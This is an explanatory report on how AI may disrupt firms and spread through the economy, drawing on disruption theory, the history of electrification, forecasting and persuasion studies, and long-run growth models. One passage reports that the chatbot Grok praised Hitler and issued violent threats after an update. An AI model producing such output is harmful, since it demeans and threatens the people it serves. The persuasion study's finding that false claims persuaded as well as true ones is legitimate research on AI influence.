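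The count of seven depends heavily on one condition, overshoot. Only 17 cases showed it, so the total could not have been higher than 17 however the experts judged the other conditions. In Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015), the economist Joshua Gans calls overshoot a side issue, since a firm can serve its present customers perfectly and still miss a new market. He would drop it, set aside the 24 cases in which incumbents were not improving, and ask in how many of the remaining 53 the incumbents suffered harm from which they never recovered. One of the study's researchers replied that overshoot was essential, because Christensen had used it to explain why low-end customers were available to entrants.

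Christensen's theory has another problem, which does not depend on overshoot alone. The four conditions show little tendency to occur together, even in examples that Christensen and his co-author chose to illustrate the theory. Seven of the 77 cases met all four, only slightly more than the four or five expected if the conditions had been distributed at random.

In *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman), Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School objects to the test itself. He complains that the theory has more than four elements, that about one expert per industry is too few, and that more than 40 articles had already tested the theory. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, however, argue in *Disruptive Innovation* (2018) that later empirical research has rarely engaged with the theory's main ideas. The small number of experts is a fair reason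 to doubt any single verdict, but many verdicts would have to be wrong in the same direction to turn seven cases into a majority.

The study also questions whether an incumbent should always fight for the new market. Kodak, which Christensen advised, moved into digital photography and for a time sold 28% of the digital cameras in North America, but it still went bankrupt. Digital cameras earned little because their owners did not have to keep buying film. Kodak's rival Fujifilm made some digital cameras too, but put more effort into applying its knowledge of chemicals and thin films to other products, such as coatings for flat screens. By King's account, Fujifilm became a $21 billion business, with only about 5% of that from digital cameras.

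### Lepore's criticism and the iPhone forecast

The historian Jill Lepore had made a broader attack in *The Disruption Machine* (2014), accusing Christensen of choosing convenient cases and ending each story at a convenient date. For example, Seagate doubled its sales between 1989 and 1990, soon after its supposed defeat, and bought Conner in 1996. Lepore also objected to applying the theory to schools, hospitals and newspapers, which have duties that disk-drive makers do not. One expert King and Baatartogtokh interviewed made a similar point about community colleges, which exist partly to admit people a profit-seeking firm might turn away.

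Christensen rejected her criticism angrily, though he agreed that people used the word "disruption" to justify whatever they already wanted to do. In a 2015 article, he, Raynor and McDonald tried to narrow the term. By their definition, Uber did not disrupt taxis, because it began with people who already took taxis and offered them a better service. They also treated the failures of disruptive start-ups as marking the theory's limits, not as evidence against it. This makes the theory hard to refute with past cases, especially since a successful start-up may turn out not to have been disruptive under their definition.

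A forecast is a better test, and Christensen made one in June 2007, when he told *BusinessWeek* that Apple was unlikely to succeed with the iPhone. He reasoned that it was a better phone for customers whom Nokia and other incumbents already wanted and would fight to keep. This followed from his theory. In his disk-drive research, only 6% of entrants that used sustaining innovations had succeeded. But the iPhone took the market, and most of the incumbents he had expected to win stopped making phones.

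Christensen and colleagues later argued that the iPhone had been disruptive because it displaced the laptop as the main way to reach the internet. This is partly true, but nobody at Harvard predicted it in 2007. Christensen and colleagues also explained Uber after the fact, sensibly arguing that regulation had left taxi firms unable to respond. If forecasters can choose which market to examine afterwards, they can find a disruption behind almost any success. Other forecasts also failed, including one that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging. The theory seems more reliable as a warning about what managers may overlook than as a way to predict winners.

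### Firms facing AI

Christensen's theory fits AI unevenly across four firms. None of them meets all four conditions King and Baatartogtokh used to test the theory, though some of these judgements are debatable.

| Firm | Was improving its product | Exceeded customers' needs | Could respond but did not | Floundered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chegg | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Stack Overflow | Doubtful | No | Partly | The forum did, the company less so |
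| Google | Yes | No | Only briefly | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Arguably | No | No |

Chegg sold students subscriptions to worked answers written by human experts. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, looked like a classic low-end rival because it made frequent mistakes in mathematics but was free and answered at once. Chegg responded in April 2023 by announcing a study assistant built on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Two weeks later, its chief executive told investors that students' interest in ChatGPT had been hurting new subscriptions since March, and the shares lost almost half their value in a day. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was 43% lower than a year earlier, and that October Chegg cut 45% of its staff.

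Christensen's usual advice would not obviously have saved Chegg, because the company saw the threat and had access to the same model. It could not charge for something that students could get free elsewhere. It also had little time to respond, since ChatGPT began to hurt it within about four months, whereas makers of small disk drives needed years of improvement before they could reach the main market. Chegg also blames Google, another incumbent, for part of its loss, and sued it in February 2025 over AI-written summaries that answer students' questions before they reach Chegg's site.

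Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Its users posted around 200,000 questions a month at the peak in the mid-2010s and fewer than 5,000 in December 2025. The number had been falling for years before ChatGPT, and many beginners complained that moderators closed their questions as duplicates or badly written. This looks more like neglect of beginners than overshoot. AI still made a large difference. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese ones, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months.

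The company has done better than its public forum. It sells businesses a private version of the site and licenses its archive of answers to AI developers, including Google and OpenAI. Much as Fujifilm did, it found another use for what it already had. But programmers have largely stopped adding to the archive, so it may become less valuable as programming languages change.

Among the firms that adopted AI, Google comes closest to the incumbent's dilemma. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind most modern chatbots, in 2017, and the company had a capable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It held the chatbot back, partly from worry about false or offensive answers. Google also had a reason of the kind Igami studied, which was that a chatbot could cannibalise its search business. Google earns most of its money when people click on advertisements beside search results,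 and a person who gets a complete answer from a chatbot may click on nothing. Google released a rival chatbot within months of ChatGPT and began putting AI-written summaries above its search results in 2024. Its search revenue was 17% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year before, so the feared cannibalisation had not appeared by then, at least in total revenue.

Microsoft used AI mainly as a sustaining innovation. Under the theory, this gives Microsoft an advantage, since a firm that already has the customers usually wins when a new technology improves what they buy. Word processors have long been a common example of overshoot, with more features than most people learn, so Microsoft may meet that condition. It does not meet the next one, because it responded early. It invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and from 2023 sold Copilot, an AI assistant,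 as a paid addition to its office software. Customers have been slower to buy it. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot subscriptions among roughly 450 million business users of its office software.

Scott Anthony, a strategy professor at Dartmouth who has written with Christensen, thinks this advantage threatens the AI companies themselves. Anthony (2025), in *I left consulting to begin teaching at Dartmouth right before the release*, points out that disruptive firms usually make money in ways that incumbents find hard to copy. He thinks Amazon, Microsoft and Google could easily copy the business models of OpenAI and Anthropic, so he expects the two companies to have limited lives as independent firms unless they find something more distinctive. The argument assumes that better models alone will not keep customers loyal. Chegg's experience gives it some support, because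 access to an excellent model did not protect Chegg when its rivals had one too.

Anthony would look for disruption in places that lack good schools and clinics. People there compare ChatGPT with having no teacher or doctor, which makes them a new-market foothold. If Christensen is right, AI services that begin with these users could improve until they compete with professionals in richer countries. A school or hospital that tests AI only against its own best staff might repeat Seagate's mistake. Regulators might block such services from competing, however, and the experts on law schools and airlines described how much regulation can matter.

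Early revenue from AI does not show that an incumbent is safe. The Catholic Church was among the first customers for Gutenberg's printing press, which it found useful for standardising its service books. But between 1518 and 1525, a third of the books printed in Germany were by Martin Luther, who challenged the Church's authority. Boston Consulting Group said in early 2024 that about 20% of its revenue came from AI-related work, but Anthony asks what will happen to consultants if clients learn to use AI without them.

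## The view that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did

ChatGPT hurt Chegg within months, but a technology can ruin one firm long before most of the economy learns to use it. People who expect AI to spread slowly usually cite the history of electricity in American factories. The economic historian Paul David made that history famous when computers were spreading but productivity was growing slowly. Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, answered that electricity had looked just as disappointing in 1900, eighteen years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York. Only 3% of American homes then had electric light, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machines.

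### From one engine to a motor on every machine

A steam-powered factory usually ran from a single engine, which turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along each floor. Leather belts carried power down from these *line shafts* to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working. Turning them could take between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

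*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers gradually abandoned this system. In the 1880s and early 1890s, they replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Electricity made sense there because the mill could bring in cheap water power from a dam upriver, but steam was still cheaper in most large plants.

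During the 1890s some firms switched to *group drive*, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric used 43 motors in its works at Schenectady, New York. A firm could shut down one department while the others kept running, and could build workshops at angles that long shafts had made impractical. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up at most about 3% of the cost of most goods, so this saved less than 1% of total costs.

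The larger gains came with *unit drive*, a separate motor for each machine, and had little to do with energy. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. Cranes could carry parts through space that belts had blocked, the rooms were brighter and cleaner, and a failed motor stopped only one machine. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, said in 1901 that factories often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. The head of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

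Engineers were describing these advantages by about 1900, yet unit drive became the most common system only around the 1920s. Few owners wanted to scrap equipment that still worked. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for separate motors. Many factories also had to generate their own electricity until the utilities built large steam turbines and could sell it cheaply. The choice wasn't obvious either, since a General Electric specialist still recommended group drive for many purposes in 1926.

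Devine's figures show how the change coincided with productivity in manufacturing. The last two columns are indexes, with 1879 as 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Manufacturing output per hour rose by 12% in the ten years to 1919 and by 72% in the ten years after. David estimated that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of this acceleration.

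David expected computers to follow a similar course. American productivity growth did rise sharply from the mid-1990s, before slowing again about ten years later. Some economists still doubted that electricity and computers had much in common. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* offers further evidence for the parallel.

### Why measured productivity can fall before it rises

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) argues that official statistics mismeasure productivity in the early years of a general-purpose technology. Statisticians calculate productivity by dividing the output they can count by the inputs they can count. A firm that adopts such a technology also has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and reorganise departments. This work has lasting value, but most of it never appears in the accounts as an investment.

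Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce $10 million of goods a year. For three years it moves ten of them to redesigning the work around a new technology. Measured output falls to $9 million a year with the same number of workers, so measured productivity drops by 10%. But if the redesign is worth what it cost, those ten workers have built an asset worth $3 million that measured output leaves out.

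All 100 workers then return to production and make $10.5 million of goods a year, so measured productivity is 5% higher than at the start. But a $3 million investment would normally earn a return, say 10% or $0.3 million a year. The statistics never counted the investment, so they count its return as a gain in efficiency. The true gain in efficiency is about $0.2 million, or 2%. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, which gives the curve its J shape.

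Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software in the United States. Including it raised the level of productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure. They inferred the size of this investment partly from the stock market value of firms that had bought the technology, so the estimate would be too high if investors overvalued those firms.

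Factories' output per unit of capital fell from 1879 to 1919 and then recovered. This seems to fit the J-curve, but the decline started before any factory had an electric motor, so electricity cannot explain all of it. The J-curve is also risky for forecasters to rely on, because a useless technology would produce the same early dip. Weak productivity figures in AI's first years are therefore poor evidence on either side. Comparing firms that have redesigned their work around AI with firms that have only bought subscriptions would be more informative.

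### Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use electrification as part of a general account of AI. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that its largest economic effects will take decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so a normal technology can still change a great deal. They present this view as a description of AI today, a prediction, and advice about how to treat it.

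They divide the path from a discovery to its effects on society into four stages. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example and a suitable measure for each. The last column draws on their essays.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Applications | AI code editors | Studies of professionals using the product | Developers have to learn from costly errors in real use |
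| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn and change habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Firms, professions and lawmakers have to reorganise |

Self-driving cars are their main example of an application that developed slowly. DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game does no harm. A self-driving car also improves with practice, but its developers could not let it crash thousands of times, so they had to extend its use gradually, over more than two decades.

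Another example is a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor had also examined about 50 uses of statistics to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still used decades-old methods, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute largely to safety.

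Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often depends on many organisations acting together. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the problems this causes. Better equipment has been available for years, so inventing still better equipment would not obviously help.

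Their central claim is that improving AI does not remove limits that lie outside it. A more capable model does not change a hospital's legal liability or a licensing law. They apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself, though they admit they are more likely to be wrong in that case. They expect slow effects even from fast progress, so they told readers not to find their view more convincing because GPT-5 was disappointing, or less convincing because of the next breakthrough.

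### Do the boldest users set the pace?

The best-known reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, in which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander responds to Narayanan and Kapoor. Alexander also helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses human abilities within a few years. He thinks the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones instead.

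A hospital that wanted Epic's tool had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without any of those steps. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says that he and many colleagues use language models to check treatment plans. He also points out that companies sometimes release products before they are safe. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler and produced violent threats after an update. Its developer briefly withdrew it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

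Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counts of users show little about what people use AI for. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Differences in the questions probably explain the gap between that figure and Alexander's 76% as much as differences in the doctors surveyed do.

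Alexander is right that AI differs from electricity in one way. A machinist in 1900 could not benefit from unit drive until the owner rebuilt the factory, while an office worker can start using a chatbot today. But a doctor who checks a plan with AI still works in the same hospital, with the same appointments, records and rules. In that respect, personal use of AI resembles the motor at Taftville, which turned the old shafts. If the largest gains require reorganizing work, rapid personal use may not bring them much sooner.

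He also argues that average use matters less than use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. A few officials with very capable AI could affect millions of people who never use it. Factory statistics are a poor guide to this because they measure how a technology changed ordinary production, not who gained power from it. AI companies also face fewer of the usual obstacles to adoption, since they have few regulators to satisfy and already know how to use their own products.

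Alexander observes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. He concludes that self-driving cars were delayed by the amount of data AI needed, which could change, rather than by a permanent limit on learning from the world. This argument answers the driving example well but works less well for medicine, where even an AI system that learned perfectly from every trial would still have to wait for the patients' outcomes.

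### Tractors and the price of labour

A technology can also spread slowly for reasons that have nothing to do with habit or organisation. American farmers took about half a century to replace horses and mules with tractors, and historians often cited this as a case of resistance to a better machine. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri challenged that explanation in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014) with a model of American agriculture from 1910 to 1960. Farmers in the model always chose the cheapest mix of horses, tractors and labour, with no delay for learning or persuasion, but adoption was still slow, close to what actually happened.

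Tractors spread slowly partly because the early ones were not very good. Many were too heavy and clumsy to work between rows of growing crops, and makers kept improving them for decades. Wages mattered even more. Horses needed a lot of human labour, but this was not a serious drawback while wages were low.

A simplified version of the farmer's choice shows how the two causes combine. A tractor pays for itself when

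w > C / h

where w is the hourly wage, C is how much more the tractor costs each year than the horses, and h is the number of hours of work it saves. If the tractor costs $300 more and saves 1,000 hours, it pays only when wages exceed 30 cents an hour. A farmer who pays 20 cents is right to keep the horses. If a better model saves 2,000 hours, the threshold falls to 15 cents and the same farmer should buy it.

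Manuelli and Seshadri's result does not rule out other obstacles to buying tractors, because a different model might fit the same history. The historian Sally Clarke, for example, found that many Midwestern farmers had enough land in the 1920s to make a tractor profitable but did not buy one until New Deal programmes made prices and credit more secure.

Even so, the tractor weakens any simple rule that important technologies take decades to spread. Some of electricity's delay had similar causes, since few machine tools suited separate motors and power was expensive until the utilities expanded. AI is already cheap compared with the wages of the people who use it. For someone who earns $40 an hour, an assistant that costs $20 a month pays for itself if it saves 30 minutes a month. If price and quality were the main obstacles, AI should spread much faster than tractors did.

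Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the subscription is only a small part of C. The full cost includes checking the AI's work, retraining people and changing procedures, which are the kind of hidden investment that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson tried to measure. Tractors needed less of this investment than electric motors did, because a tractor pulled the same plough across the same field, while electric motors required new factories. AI may therefore spread more slowly in trades that must reorganise their work to use it.

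### Could any observation refute the view?

Critics also complain that the normal-technology view is compatible with almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor count transformative technologies as normal, expect unpredictable effects, and describe their thesis as a weak claim that many readers find "almost tautological". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that they seem to expect AI that could eventually do much of what people do. When machines replaced muscle, people could turn to mental work, but it is unclear what they would turn to if AI did that too. *AI is not normal technology* accepts much of what they write about slow adoption but thinks AI could change human life more than any earlier invention.

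These objections are mostly about how large the change will be, while the electricity comparison is about how fast it will happen. On speed, the view does exclude some outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it implausible that AI will automate a large part of the economy at once. When *AI 2027* asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much as it did in 2025. The view would be wrong if AI replaced workers across many industries within a year or two, with little reorganisation beforehand.

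Their account is harder to test because it includes advice. They say that people could choose very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*, so if a sudden upheaval came, they could blame bad choices rather than their account. But they have not made that excuse in advance. They say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about the whole framework. They also made two narrower predictions that people can check without waiting decades.

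### The forecasting prediction

The first prediction is that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. This applies particularly to teams of humans, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. An AI that beat an average person, or even a single expert, would therefore not refute the prediction.

Their reason is that much of the uncertainty about such events cannot be removed by thinking harder. Contests often use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event's true probability on the available evidence is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

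q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part of the error is the same for every forecaster. For a candidate with a 60% chance of winning, it is 0.24. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected error of 0.25, so a perfect forecaster would do better by only 0.01 on average. If good teams already come this close, even a brilliant AI system could beat them only slightly.

Alexander replied that people did not evolve for forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that better polls would lower the limit for everyone. The weak point in their argument is the evidence behind q. An AI system that can read far more local news than any team may find a reason to say 90% where others say 60%. If it was right, it would gain much more than 0.01.

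The best human forecasters still beat AI in 2025. In October, *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier contests, had a Brier score of 0.081 on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test, where lower is better. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Professional forecasters also clearly beat the best bots in a second-quarter contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. But a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in the site's summer cup, ahead of most of the human competitors.

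The institute projected that models would match superforecasters on ForecastBench around late 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved greatly since those contests, so the 2025 scores are weak evidence about who would win today. Matching superforecasters on ForecastBench would not refute the prediction, because AI would have to beat trained teams by a worthwhile margin on geopolitical questions. ForecastBench also includes questions on other subjects, such as share prices and the weather.

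### The persuasion prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". The largest relevant test is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 people held written conversations with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

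The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, compared with 6.9 points for professional canvassers, 4.7 for ordinary members of the public and about 13 for AI. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7 points, still well behind the AI.

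AI's advantage came mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

The fourth experiment comes closer to testing the prediction because it measured an action rather than a change of opinion. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Participants gave up money, but a small gift to a good cause is hardly against the interest of someone who wants to help. In a direct test, researchers would have to try to persuade people to do something harmful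 to themselves, such as sending their savings to a fraudster, and they could not ethically let the attempt succeed.

The evidence therefore doesn't contradict the exact prediction, but it seems to weaken the reasoning behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor chose persuasion as a task in which, unlike in chess, human limitations would not give AI a decisive advantage. In written conversation, the speed at which people can find and type facts turned out to be such a limitation. However, the human persuaders could not use AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor consider people together with their tools. A canvasser with an AI assistant might have done as well as AI alone.

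The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and the researchers could not detect any increase in giving among those who had talked to AI compared with the others. A campaign that wanted lasting results would probably have to reach people repeatedly, and would first have to get them to spend a quarter of an hour talking to the AI.

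## The view that AI will break the historical pattern

Electricity took decades to change factories, but some forecasters doubt that it is a good guide to AI. They argue that economic growth has sped up before and could do so again, that AI could do much of the reorganising that delayed electricity's effects, and that AI systems can act without anyone directing each step. Their predicted dates for an upheaval range from the late 2020s to the end of the century.

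### Growth that speeds up as the economy grows

World economic growth appears to have sped up over the long run, although growth in the United States has looked steady since 1820, with output per person rising by an average of 1.7% a year. Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years.

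The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but any number of people can use the same idea. A larger population has more people who might think of something useful, and everyone can share the result. For most of history, better techniques produced more food, which supported more people, who came up with more ideas.

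A companion essay, Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), illustrates this with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, machinery, skill and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, machinery and skill doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input grows from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

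The usual equation for this kind of growth is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where Y is the size of the economy, t is time, a sets the overall pace, and b measures how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of aY^b. If b is zero, the rate never changes and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, the rate rises as the economy grows. The solution is

Y = (Y₀^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b)

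where Y₀ is the starting size. The part in brackets shrinks to zero, which makes Y infinite, when

t = 1 / (abY₀^b) = 1 / (b × g)

where g is the growth rate at the start. Mathematicians call such a point a *singularity*, and forecasters have borrowed the word for a technological upheaval.

If b is 0.5 and the economy is growing at 4% a year, it reaches infinite size after 1 / (0.5 × 0.04) = 50 years.

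| Years from now | Growth rate | Size of the economy | Size if growth had stayed at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 8% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 20% | 25 | 5.0 |
| 49 | 200% | 2,500 | 7.1 |

The first doubling takes about 15 years, and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before. An unlimited number of doublings therefore fits into about 50 years.

Roodman fitted a version of this equation, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. His preferred value of b was 0.55, and the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* restates the result as a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. Roodman, who does not expect infinite output, takes the date as a sign that growth could rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that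 the economy could collapse.

The formula gives a reason to distrust the 2047 date. World output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. With b at 0.55, an economy growing at that rate in 2019 would reach infinity around 2070. To reach infinity by 2047, the economy would have needed to be growing at about 6.5% in 2019. Roodman found a similar mismatch when he tested his model on one period at a time. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicted from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower.

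Growth probably slowed partly because richer people began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer led to a larger population. Ideas may also be getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort must double in that time to keep progress steady. Roodman replies that growth can still accelerate if investment in research rises fast enough.

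AI could restore the link between a richer economy and a larger workforce, which falling birth rates broke. A richer economy could build more computers and run more AI workers on them, without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. If those workers could replace people in most jobs, including research, the same equations would predict accelerating growth again. This version of the argument depends on what AI can do and doesn't require an estimate of the population in 5000 BCE.

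### Hanson's three modes of growth

The economist Robin Hanson thinks growth has changed pace in a few large steps. His 1998 paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides history into periods of hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady growth rate. World output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. It was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and in his model the doubling time falls to 6.3 years as the transition from farming to industry is completed.

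Each growth mode was more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next mode were faster by a similar factor, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson thought the next mode might begin within a century.

His figures for timing were much less consistent than his figures for speed. If industry had lasted only as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Three periods are also a very small sample for predicting a fourth.

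### How reliable are the ancient figures?

Ben Garfinkel, who researches the governance of AI, checked the history behind these models in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Newer archaeological data gave little support to the idea that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy. Garfinkel agreed that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but thought a one-off change explained the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

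In the discussion below Garfinkel's essay, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, while any value above zero leads to infinity. He conceded that the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may offer no more insight than verbal debate, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that growth comes in bursts which are now over. But he did not find bursts especially reassuring, because if Hanson's next growth mode doubled output every few days or weeks, another might follow within days and double it in seconds.

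The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted, in a comment on the essay, that a 50% error in the population estimate for the year 1 could remove the apparent speed-up between ancient and medieval times. He thought the argument still largely held, because growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, when the figures become more reliable. Garfinkel's criticism most weakens forecasts that name a year, because they need the whole curve to be right. It gives less support to the view that growth is steady, because both sides agree that the pace has changed at least once.

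### Earlier dates for the singularity

People have been extending curves like these for more than a century. The American historian Henry Adams calculated that the world's coal output had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and proposed a general "Law of Acceleration", which he later applied to human thought. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal output grew about twelvefold between 1900 and 2025, whereas doubling every ten years would have increased it almost 6,000-fold.

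In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the equation with b above zero to 2,000 years of population estimates. They predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a day they apparently chose as a joke. The curve began to fail within a decade, as population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. The growth rate has since fallen by half.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern in the intervals between landmark events, which seemed to halve each time and to reach zero around 2040. He also gives reasons to doubt it, and mentions that he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see the singularity. A historian in 1525 could have listed Western printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps had kept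 halving, they would have added up to 96 years and reached zero in 1540. Schmidhuber suggests that people remember recent events in more detail, so any list of milestones becomes crowded towards the end.

This is a serious problem for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who supports his forecast partly with lists of milestones drawn up by modern historians. It matters less for Roodman and Hanson, who used estimates of total output.

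Kurzweil expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. He accepts that any single technology follows an *S-curve*, growing quickly and then levelling off as it nears a limit, but he argues that a new technology takes over each time, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, replies that anything that grows under competition eventually meets a limit. He thinks the whole series of technologies follows one large S-curve and is now near its middle.

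The data cannot easily settle this, because the two curves look almost the same at first. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate is

r(1 − Y/K)

where r is the rate at the very start, Y is the present level and K is the limit. A technology that began by growing at 40% a year would still be growing at 38% when it had reached 5% of its limit, and noisy figures could easily hide the difference. Kurzweil says that he and Modis disagree only about when the levelling off will come.

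S-curves are not reliable for forecasting either. In 2005 Modis fitted one to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72%, though he called the figure notional. Fisher and Severini report that use in the United States is around 92% and still rising.

### Could AI do the reorganising?

Even if growth can accelerate, the gains from AI might still be delayed until people rearrange their work, as they were with the electric motor. But unlike a motor, an AI system might help reorganize a firm by rewriting its procedures, connecting its databases and instructing its staff.

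Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected companies to get what he called a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that would join a firm much as a new employee does and use its existing email, documents and software, so the firm would have little to rearrange. The firm could also copy an AI worker that had learned a job, whereas it has to train each person separately. Aschenbrenner thought earlier AI tools would take so much effort to fit into a business that many firms would still be struggling with them when these workers arrived. The economic effect might then come in a jump.

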